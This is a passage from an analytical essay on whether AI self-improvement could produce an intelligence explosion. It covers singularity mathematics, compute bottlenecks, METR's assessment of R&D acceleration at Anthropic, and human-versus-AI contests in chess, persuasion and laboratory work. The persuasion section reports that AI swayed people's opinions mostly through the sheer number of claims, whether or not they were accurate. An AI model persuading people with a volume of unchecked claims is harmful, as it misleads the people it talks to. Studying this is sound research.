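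Under Ord's theorem, a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. If the nth generation takes 1/n of a year, there is no singularity, even if each generation multiplies capability by a vast and rapidly growing factor. If it takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, a singularity occurs after about a hundred years, even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to capability.

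Ord thinks it very unlikely that AI developers can make generation times arbitrarily short. Rewriting the software that lets a model use tools may take seconds, but doing this repeatedly without changing the model would probably bring only limited gains. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

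In his most plausible story, therefore, capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI does more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and later it levels off. It might level off well before AI reaches the limits of intelligence, because neural networks may be far from the best possible design and training data leaves out much of what people know but never write down.

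A minimum generation time may matter less in practice than it does mathematically. Suppose the first round takes 12 months, each round doubles capability, and each takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. With no minimum, capability reaches a singularity, becoming infinite, after ten years. A minimum of one month per round has no effect until the 25th round, more than nine years in. In both cases, capability passes a million times its starting level after about eight years and nine months. With the minimum, capability at the ten-year mark is about 8.6 billion times its starting level.

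If capability on this scale translated into power over the world, most of what people fear or hope for from an intelligence explosion would already have happened by then. Ord's theorem is a strong argument against literal singularities, but a much weaker one against a period of growth too fast for anyone to keep up with.

### What measurements can and can't settle

Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can't show which of these paths AI is on without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, because a singularity also depends on what happens at every later level of capability. An AI could improve more than proportionally for years and then slow down, or improve slowly at first and accelerate later. Thorstad makes essentially the same objection to Chalmers, but it applies equally to critics who point to a stretch of slow progress.

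Even a rising growth rate does not show that a singularity is coming. If an index of AI capability rose by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t^2), where t is the number of months. That is faster than exponential but has no singularity. Someone who applied the growth equation to the first three months would wrongly infer one.

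The measurements would also have to be extremely accurate near the threshold. If r is 1.05, the growth rate doubles by the time capability has increased a million-fold, and if r is 0.95, it halves. In either case, the growth rate changes by only about 3.5 per cent with each doubling of capability. Nobody could detect a change that small, because published estimates of the yearly reduction in training compute range from 2-fold to 400-fold.

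Ord still counts more-than-proportional improvement as some evidence for an explosion. He suggests tracking how returns change over time, and how far and how fast developers can shorten the rounds. He also thinks it may be good to require leading AI companies to report their generation times. This seems sensible, since companies can measure training time much more reliably than anyone can measure intelligence.

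AI research could become dangerously fast without continuing to accelerate. If AI made the whole process run ten times as fast, a decade of progress at the human pace would take a year. Ord warns that this alone would bring many of the dangers of an explosion, because society would have far less time to respond to each new system.

Ten times as much research effort wouldn't necessarily produce a decade of progress every year. If difficulty grows exponentially and resources already grow tenfold a year, a one-off tenfold increase in effort brings progress forward by only one year. Sustaining a decade of progress per year would require resources to grow tenfold about every five weeks, and if those resources include chips and power stations, faster thinking alone won't provide them.

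## How much does fast, plentiful AI labour speed up AI research?

AI systems can supply a great deal of labour, but AI research also needs computing power, data and time. Researchers think of ideas, write code and interpret results, while chips run the experiments that show which ideas work. Models need data to learn from, and a long training run takes weeks or months no matter how many researchers there are.

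In 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and other researchers wrote that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report. That is about a thousand times as much labour. They also wrote that obstacles such as limited hardware, diminishing returns and the difficulty of automating everything could prevent an intelligence explosion.

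Experiments use a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10 per cent.

Data may be easy to produce in some fields and scarce in others. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how an AI can write many mathematics problems, keep only those whose answers prove correct, and use them to train its successor. This doesn't work in fields where answers are hard to check, so AI there would have to learn more from fewer examples, which may take new methods.

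Little is public about how long a full round of AI self-improvement takes. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Training runs can overlap, so we can't work out the length of a round from those dates.

### When labour outruns computing power

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If chips become 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of chips to researchers by about σ per cent. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

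Let L be labour and K the computing power available for experiments, both starting at 1. With equal weights, research effort is

F = (0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

F = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/K).

Ten times the labour raises F from 1 to 1.82. As L grows further, 0.5/L shrinks towards zero and F approaches 2K, so if K stays at 1, unlimited labour at most doubles research effort. Doubling the computing power would raise the limit on F to 4.

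If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and F = (0.5√L + 0.5√K)^2. F has no ceiling as L grows, because the labour term keeps growing regardless of K.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,500 | none |

A million-fold increase in labour can therefore speed up research hardly at all or a great deal. The ceiling can be high even if labour and computing power are complements, since it is 512 at an elasticity of 0.9.

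The same elasticity may not hold over the whole range. If σ were 2 throughout, a large enough staff could make rapid progress with no computing power, because F would still be L/4. Researchers can run fewer experiments if they design them better, but they still have to run some. An elasticity above 1 is therefore more believable for a tenfold increase in labour than for a million-fold one.

### What AI companies' spending shows

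In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of four companies. Their 27 yearly observations cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years, so they looked at how far each company shifted from people to chips.

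In the baseline model, the estimated elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour is 2.58. When the price of computing power halves relative to wages, companies therefore use about six times as much of it per employee. On this estimate, a large supply of AI labour could make up for a fixed supply of chips.

Their second model counts experiments instead of computing power. An idea that helps a small AI model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need to test it at close to full size. Such tests have become more expensive as AI models have grown, even though each calculation has become cheaper. The estimated elasticity in the second model is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

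The data can't settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that computing for experiments was nine times that for final training runs in the same year, though the two sources may define research differently. An error of the same factor every year wouldn't affect the elasticities, but an error that changed over time would, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it could badly distort the second model. That model also uses training computing to explain research computing, which they had calculated from training computing.

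They also had to estimate many of the wages, their headcounts include staff who do no research, and four companies are a small sample. I think they are right to interpret both results with caution, and that the study is more useful for showing that we need to know how small an experiment can be and still predict what will happen in a large model.

The value of σ affects whether software progress can accelerate by itself. If σ is above 1, acceleration requires the returns ratio λ/β to exceed 1, as in the growth equation. If σ is below 1, better algorithms would have to make further improvements easier to find. If they did, a fixed number of human researchers could already produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

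### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

Eth and Davidson (2025) and Erdil and colleagues (2024) both estimated the returns ratio from historical data on software research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both found that algorithmic progress wouldn't accelerate with a fixed research effort. This doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate if better algorithms also supplied more researchers. Whitfill and Wu read Erdil and colleagues as finding that returns might then be high enough for acceleration, based on imperfect evidence that varies from field to field.

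Cunningham and colleagues estimate the ratio more directly. When progress is steady, the returns ratio equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take efficiency to triple every year and assume research effort does too, because staff and chips have both grown at about that rate. This gives a returns ratio of 1, which is exactly at the threshold.

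They then ask how much a better model helps with research, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. A model gains about 6.5 points each time its effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so one more point takes roughly 15 per cent more effective compute. To keep the loop going, each point must make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

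Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent a point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, if a company gained one point by buying chips, the loop would eventually add about 0.6 of a point, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 points including the first. AI would more than double the benefit of the purchase, but progress would still depend on outside resources. They stress that the 9 per cent figure has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

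Their conclusion depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well. They list estimates of algorithmic progress at the frontier from about 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. If progress is tenfold and research effort still triples, the returns ratio is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so the loop would already sustain itself. If progress is 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to 18 per cent. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

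Another way of using their model suggests a weaker loop. Companies should spend more on running AI researchers as those researchers become more important, so their share of the research budget is a rough measure of how much they contribute. Given the published estimates of how far better models can replace more copies, a gain of 9 per cent a point would mean that companies already spend 30 to 60 per cent of their research budgets on running AI researchers. No company has published the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low. If so, either engineers overestimate how much AI helps, or the older estimates of what a better model is worth are out of date.

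Acceleration might also come in spurts, for the same reason as in Amdahl's law. If AI could improve only one part of the training process, progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the rest.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be only 1.7 times stronger, going from 9 to 15 per cent. Naam says that he could well be wrong, since forecasters have often underestimated AI, and that we need better data.

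### Faster tasks and faster progress

AI speeds up particular tasks far more than it speeds up research as a whole. Anthropic reports that a piece of training code runs about 52 times faster after Claude optimises it. This can't make a company's research 52 times faster, because most of its work is on other tasks.

Code that a company depends on also usually has less room for improvement. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that shortened a language model's training by 1 per cent. That can be worth a lot of money at a large company, but it is far smaller than a 52-fold improvement.

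In August 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research. InfoCom describes this as work that AI completes with only broad supervision, and gives a figure of 1 per cent for March. If that work took no time and the rest went no faster, research would speed up by a factor of only 1.35. A larger speed-up would require AI to help people with the rest of the work too.

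| What the figure measures | Size |
|---|---|
| Running speed of one piece of training code after Claude optimised it | about 52 times |
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity with its best internal model | about 12 times |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, from 2024 to mid-2026 | about 8 times |
| Technical workers' estimates of their own productivity, in a METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times |
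| Rate at which Anthropic's models improve, compared with the rate before October 2025 | about 1.9 times |

Studies of software developers elsewhere show a similar loss between writing code and releasing software. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues reported that developers produced 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding much more than releases of finished software. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and make the parts work together. Most of these developers don't need to run large experiments, so a shortage of chips can't explain the gap.

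### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence on the overall effect comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and about 15 interviews with staff.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), an Argentine news report, describes this as doing in one year what would once have taken two. Allowing for more than statistical error, METR judges that the true figure could easily be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

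That is faster than Anthropic's earlier estimates. In September the company said it saw no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card Anthropic published that month for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and a later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR got a higher number partly because it included newer, unreleased models. Thezvi concedes that people who look only at public models can still argue that there was one jump and no lasting change of pace.

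METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it, with wide uncertainty. If so, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, so even METR's figures imply slightly less than a twofold acceleration from AI.

METR cautions that the index may exaggerate the real gain because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, on which AI improves fastest. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But the same measurements could understate the gain once AI takes over more of the research.

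METR gives very little weight to the staff's twelvefold estimate, which came from informal Slack polls. People put little effort into their answers, and how fast individuals work is different from how fast the company does. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the use of a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them.

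Outsiders can't check most of the case because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much".

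Some of the redactions don't seem to help Anthropic's image. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thinks the company's public risk report in August understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

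### How much of the acceleration is labour

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic may have increased the computing power it uses for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that we should expect this. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong reason to give them more chips. He calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once this extra computing power is counted.

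He illustrates this with a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

This is the case of σ = 1, with slightly unequal weights. Doubling both labour and research computing doubles the pace of research, but doubling labour alone makes it only 1.46 times as fast. With fixed computing power, doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times the labour, and a thousand times the labour makes research 45 times as fast.

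The extra chips count partly as AI's contribution if Anthropic bought them because AI had made its researchers more productive. But a company that couldn't get the chips would have gained less from the same AI, so Tadepalli thinks his result favours rules that restrict research computing over other ways of slowing progress.

We can't tell from the staff's estimates and METR's measurement whether fixed computing power puts a low ceiling on the speedup from extra labour or staff overestimated their productivity. Suppose their labour really was worth 12 times as much, and computing power stayed fixed. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, research would go 1.85 times as fast, very close to what METR measured. In Greenblatt's model it would go 3.9 times as fast. A 1.9-fold speedup in his model requires only about 3.2 times the labour, so his model would also fit if staff had overestimated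 their productivity nearly fourfold. The comparison is also inexact because the twelvefold figure is for the newest model and METR's covers a whole year.

### Naam's case and the replies

Naam wrote his essay two months before METR's report, and Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* sums up his argument. Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. He expects each gain in ability to speed up research less than the one before, and further acceleration to need exponentially more money and computing power. He also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

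Others have reached similar conclusions. The writer Theo Jaffee points out that, in OpenAI's data, AI hadn't fully automated even the smaller research tasks. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find.

METR's report weakens Naam's point about acceleration, at least for Anthropic, but it doesn't refute him on OpenAI, which the report didn't study. It supports him on automation, because Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the speed-up came from AI assistance rather than from AI doing research by itself. They saw some signs that this would change soon. But if AI that can do only short pieces of research has nearly doubled the pace, AI can matter a great deal without automating the whole process.

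The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the main argument for expecting a much larger speedup. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics and competitive programming, where AI went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years because it could practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers. He estimates that AI already works about ten times as fast as a person. It can also work all 168 hours of the week, so he estimates that one automated researcher would produce roughly 50 times as much as a human.

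Patel may well be right about small experiments, which give a clear score in minutes or hours. The comparison with mathematics is weaker when a result depends on a large training run. An AI can check a proof without extra chips, but an AI doing AI research often has to wait for them. In Greenblatt's model, 50 times the labour with the same chips makes research 8.6 times as fast. With equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the same increase in labour makes research 1.96 times as fast.

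METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This matters because METR saw far more information than any outside critic. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its present view. Progress could also continue without accelerating further, so the finding doesn't show how much additional AI labour would speed up research.

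### Bottlenecks and rising difficulty

Bottlenecks and super-polynomial difficulty can both make extra labour disappointing, but for different reasons. A bottleneck caps the gain from increasing one input alone. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, a thousand times the labour only doubles research effort, but increasing both labour and computing power a thousandfold also increases research effort a thousandfold. Super-polynomial difficulty means that each further step takes more resources than the last, even when a company increases every input.

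So far, the evidence for bottlenecks is better. Individual workers report much larger gains than their company shows, developers write far more code than they release, and Anthropic seems to need more chips to make full use of its AI. With unlimited AI labour and an elasticity of 0.5, a company could expand its research only as fast as its supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Better AI can speed up that growth by earning money to buy more chips, though factories and power stations take time to build.

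Super-polynomial difficulty is harder to find in the record of algorithmic progress. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. If research effort grew about threefold a year over those years, efficiency rose nearly in proportion to a power of that effort, which is a polynomial relationship. But seven years of data can't rule out that difficulty rises more steeply at higher levels.

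On the ECI, growth in the effective compute required does look exponential, because each added point takes about 15 per cent more. A million-fold increase in effective compute would add about 90 points. But each point also raises research productivity by a percentage, so these gains compound too. At 9 per cent a point, 90 points would make research more than 2,000 times as productive. That is still much less than a million-fold, so the loop would not sustain itself.

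Companies could test the two explanations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling both helped far more than doubling either alone, the main problem would be a shortage of one input. If doubling both helped little, and less each year, research would be getting harder too quickly for more AI labour to easily make up for it.

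## Can humans with tools and institutions keep up?

Comparing an AI with an unaided person overstates the AI's lead. People have computers, libraries, colleagues and institutions, and they control most of the world's money, land and machinery. Several writers think these resources make up for most of an AI's advantages in speed and scale, and that the remaining advantages matter little.

### The case that they can

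In March 2026 François Chollet, a researcher who specialises in measuring AI's abilities, objected to talk of a future AI with an IQ of 10,000. In earlier work he had defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into skill. In posts quoted by Noahpinion, he argues that intelligence is a conversion ratio with a best possible value, rather than an unlimited quantity like height. Improving it, he says, is like "making the ball rounder" and eventually makes little difference.

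Suppose someone has to identify one item among a million by asking yes-or-no questions. Each answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so even a perfect reasoner can't be sure of finishing in fewer than 20 questions. A person who needs 25 is 80 per cent as efficient. If each question is a month-long experiment, the perfect reasoner takes 20 months and the person takes 25.

Chollet grants that even smart individuals aren't quite at the optimum, and that machines will be faster and have unlimited memory with perfect recall. But he thinks people can get most of these advantages from external tools.

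In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls humans "universal explainers", able to understand anything that has an explanation. This is a stronger claim than the argument that a person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, because it covers creating explanations as well as following steps. On this view, an AI could surpass people only in speed and memory, and people can increase both with technology.

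DragonGod, who argued that intelligence may be very hard to increase, questions whether any thought is beyond human reach. Humans solve problems that chimpanzees never will, but DragonGod doubts that an AI could surpass humans in the same way, because a person who runs out of working memory can use paper or a computer. On this view, humans have already reached universality, and there is no higher level for an AI to reach.

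In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from turning those methods into products, and from the slower spread of the products through society. Their argument doesn't depend on how intelligent AI becomes. Electricity did little for productivity until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines, nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

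Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the outside world to limit how fast AI can learn. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours, by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers had to make each round of driving safe enough before they could try a larger one. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale up such experiments rapidly.

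### What people could do with unlimited time

Deutsch's argument is about what people could eventually understand. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. A person who did one of these operations every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need about 63,000 years to produce one token. A computer could do it in a moment, but then the computer would be running the model and the person would only be reading the output.

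Gwern makes a similar point about an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks. The ant could perhaps understand human civilisation, but no such ant has ever existed, and the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant. Gwern also wonders how the ant would come to use its notebooks well.

It's also doubtful that universality is all or nothing. If understanding quantum physics takes only time and paper, then almost any adult who lived long enough could work it out alone, but few teachers would expect that. If some people could do it and others couldn't, then either there is a sharp boundary within the human population or universality comes in degrees. If it comes in degrees, an AI might have more of it than any human.

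Even if Deutsch is right, a difference in speed and memory can determine who wins a contest. DragonGod concedes that an AI might solve, in a reasonable time, problems that would take human scientists centuries. For example, a company loses the patent on a drug if a competitor discovers it first, even if the company would have discovered the same drug a hundred years later.

### How good are the tools?

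Chollet's argument depends on people being close to the optimum in the abilities that matter. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that intelligence isn't a single number and that AI may well run into bottlenecks and plateaus, but that this is no reason to expect it to stop close to the human range. The near-tie between AI and expert forecasters is what we would expect if irreducible error left little room for improvement. But chess engines have shown that the best human players were far from the optimum.

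Chollet's argument also depends on tools and teamwork supplying what an individual lacks. Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, had suggested a year before Chollet that people may be near the limit in some abilities, but he thinks Chollet overestimates groups, because each member has to find a pattern alone and then compress it into words before anyone else can use it. An AI can work with a pattern spread across a huge amount of data without explaining it to anyone, and Smith thinks it might exploit his "cloud laws" this way.

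Smith's example of knowledge that people can't easily pass on comes from the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the machines that print advanced chips. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says that nobody at Zeiss knows how the company does it, because the method is spread among its employees as countless small tricks, which some of them use without noticing. He suggests that an AI with cameras and sensors throughout a factory could collect such tricks and test improvements on them much faster than people do.

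Zeiss also supports Chollet's view, since it has achieved something as an institution that none of its members fully understands. But it can't copy itself. If Smith's factory AI worked, its owner could install what it had learned in a second factory almost immediately, though so far this is speculation.

A reader of Noahpinion objects that people already control systems whose laws they don't know. Engineers use controllers that measure how far a machine has drifted from its target and correct it with a simple rule, and the reader thinks AI has improved on these only marginally. This is a good objection for systems with a known target and a quick response, but a weaker one for something like language, where simple rules failed.

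### Slow institutions help and hinder both sides

The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe seem real and are a strong reason to doubt that AI could transform medicine or manufacturing in a few months. But a government that needs years to approve a new use of AI may also need years to notice and restrict a harmful one, which is why Ord worries about society's response if AI research runs ten times as fast.

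The delays are also shortest where an AI needs nobody's permission. Hospitals and road regulators can hold back a product until they trust it, but no institution has to approve a chatbot's conversation with someone who has chosen to talk to it. How well people keep up therefore depends heavily on the setting, and results have differed widely across games, persuasion and laboratory work.

### How large a lead wins a game?

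Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2,882 with the 3,358 of Komodo, probably the top chess engine in 2016. Under the Elo formula, that 476-point gap gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time.

But some of that score would probably come from draws. Komodo would also score 0.94 if it won 88 per cent of its games and drew the rest. Carlsen would then never win a match, and would tie one only by drawing all five games, about once in 40,000 matches.

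Engines have improved considerably since then. Computer rating lists now put Stockfish, usually the strongest engine, at around 3,650, nearly 770 points above Carlsen's peak. That gap implies an expected score of about 0.99, but the comparison is loose because engines earn these ratings by playing one another, not people.

Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of computing power adds 70 Elo points in chess. A decisive lead of 476 points then takes about 110 times the computing power of an otherwise identical opponent, far less than a million-fold advantage.

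### Chess with a handicap

Chess players normally start with equal forces, which is rarely true in other conflicts. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, to play people when it starts without one or more of its pieces. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs these versions on his home computers.

Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost to the chess engine Leela even when it started without a knight (14–2) or a rook (9.5–4.5). They drew an even faster match in which Leela started without its queen.

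People do better with more time. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports on 31 slow games played in November 2025 between the engine, which started without one of its rooks, and tournament players with an average rating of 2,166. The engine won 18, drew eight and lost five. It moved at blitz speed throughout and played up to 12 games at once on one graphics card. Kaufman estimates from these results that a player rated about 2,400, the level of an international master, would break even in slow games at rook odds, and that knight odds would suit a strong grandmaster rated about 2,600.

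| Handicap | Opponent | Time for each player | Engine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | a few minutes | won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | a few minutes | won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen | Nakamura | even less | drew the match |
| Rook | Jerusalem players | 90 minutes or more | won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
| Knight | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | slow | lost the match |
| Queen for a knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | a few minutes | lost 14–20 |

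Benjamin's win shows that a good player with a large enough head start can beat a much stronger one, though the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* describes the win as close. Xiong won a $300 prize that Kaufman had offered in March 2026 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games, in which the engine started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. More than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds produced only one winner, and even Xiong had a losing record on his first day, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

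Comparing fast and slow games gives a rough measure of how much a person would gain by thinking faster. In a 60-move game, each player had about five minutes under the usual blitz rules and two hours in Jerusalem, 24 times as long. Kaufman estimates that people play about 600 Elo points better against the engine with the longer time, or about 130 points for each doubling. By that estimate, a player who could think 24 times as fast would score about 97 per cent against an ordinary copy of himself. The true figure may be lower, because many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers who were probably stronger than their ratings.

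The players who beat the engine in Jerusalem simplified the position until their extra material decided the game. The engine won by keeping the position complicated until its opponent made a mistake. All the players who won had at least 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 92 per cent.

Outside chess, people currently have something like an enormous material advantage over any AI. The odds games suggest that such an advantage can outweigh superior skill, and that people can best use it by keeping the contest simple. They also suggest that the advantage people need isn't fixed. Kaufman reports that improvements to the engine's search have made it much better at rook odds, even though it still uses a year-old neural network.

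### Persuasion by text

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion, a skill that seems to depend on understanding people, in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was human.

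The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and randomly chosen members of the public moved them 4.7 points. None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI average.

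To narrow the gap, the researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved by one point, which could be chance, and remained 4.1 points behind. The researchers also limited another group of AI persuaders to the debaters' writing speed and message length, and that group's lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

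Normally the AI wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The faster AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, so the number of claims seems to matter more than whether they are true.

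This is unusually direct evidence for the view that quantity is enough. At human speed, the AI argued about as well as elite debaters, and with its extra speed and volume it clearly beat them. The match at human speed is approximate, since the data are consistent with a difference of nearly two points either way. Slowing the AI also had effects besides reducing its number of claims, such as making it less enjoyable to talk to.

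A million-fold increase in speed would make an AI little more persuasive in a single conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about four points, and on the same curve another four points would take about 114 claims. The AI already writes about 1,900 words in a conversation, which takes eight minutes to read. Three times as many would take nearly 25 minutes, and the reader would probably give up. Copies are more useful than speed because they can talk to more people.

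In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, while AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinion had faded by September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among people who answered again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effects of AI and the canvassers on donations were no longer detectable.

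The contest also suited AI in some ways. Everyone communicated by text, the persuaders were strangers, and the humans among them couldn't paste in prepared passages or type while they waited for a reply. A doctor writing to a patient, or a friend to a friend, might do much better. The participants were also paid to keep reading, whereas most people can ignore a message from a political campaign.

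### Laboratory work

The clearest evidence on laboratory work comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, who had almost no laboratory experience, had eight weeks to complete a series of biological tasks, three of which formed the core sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models.

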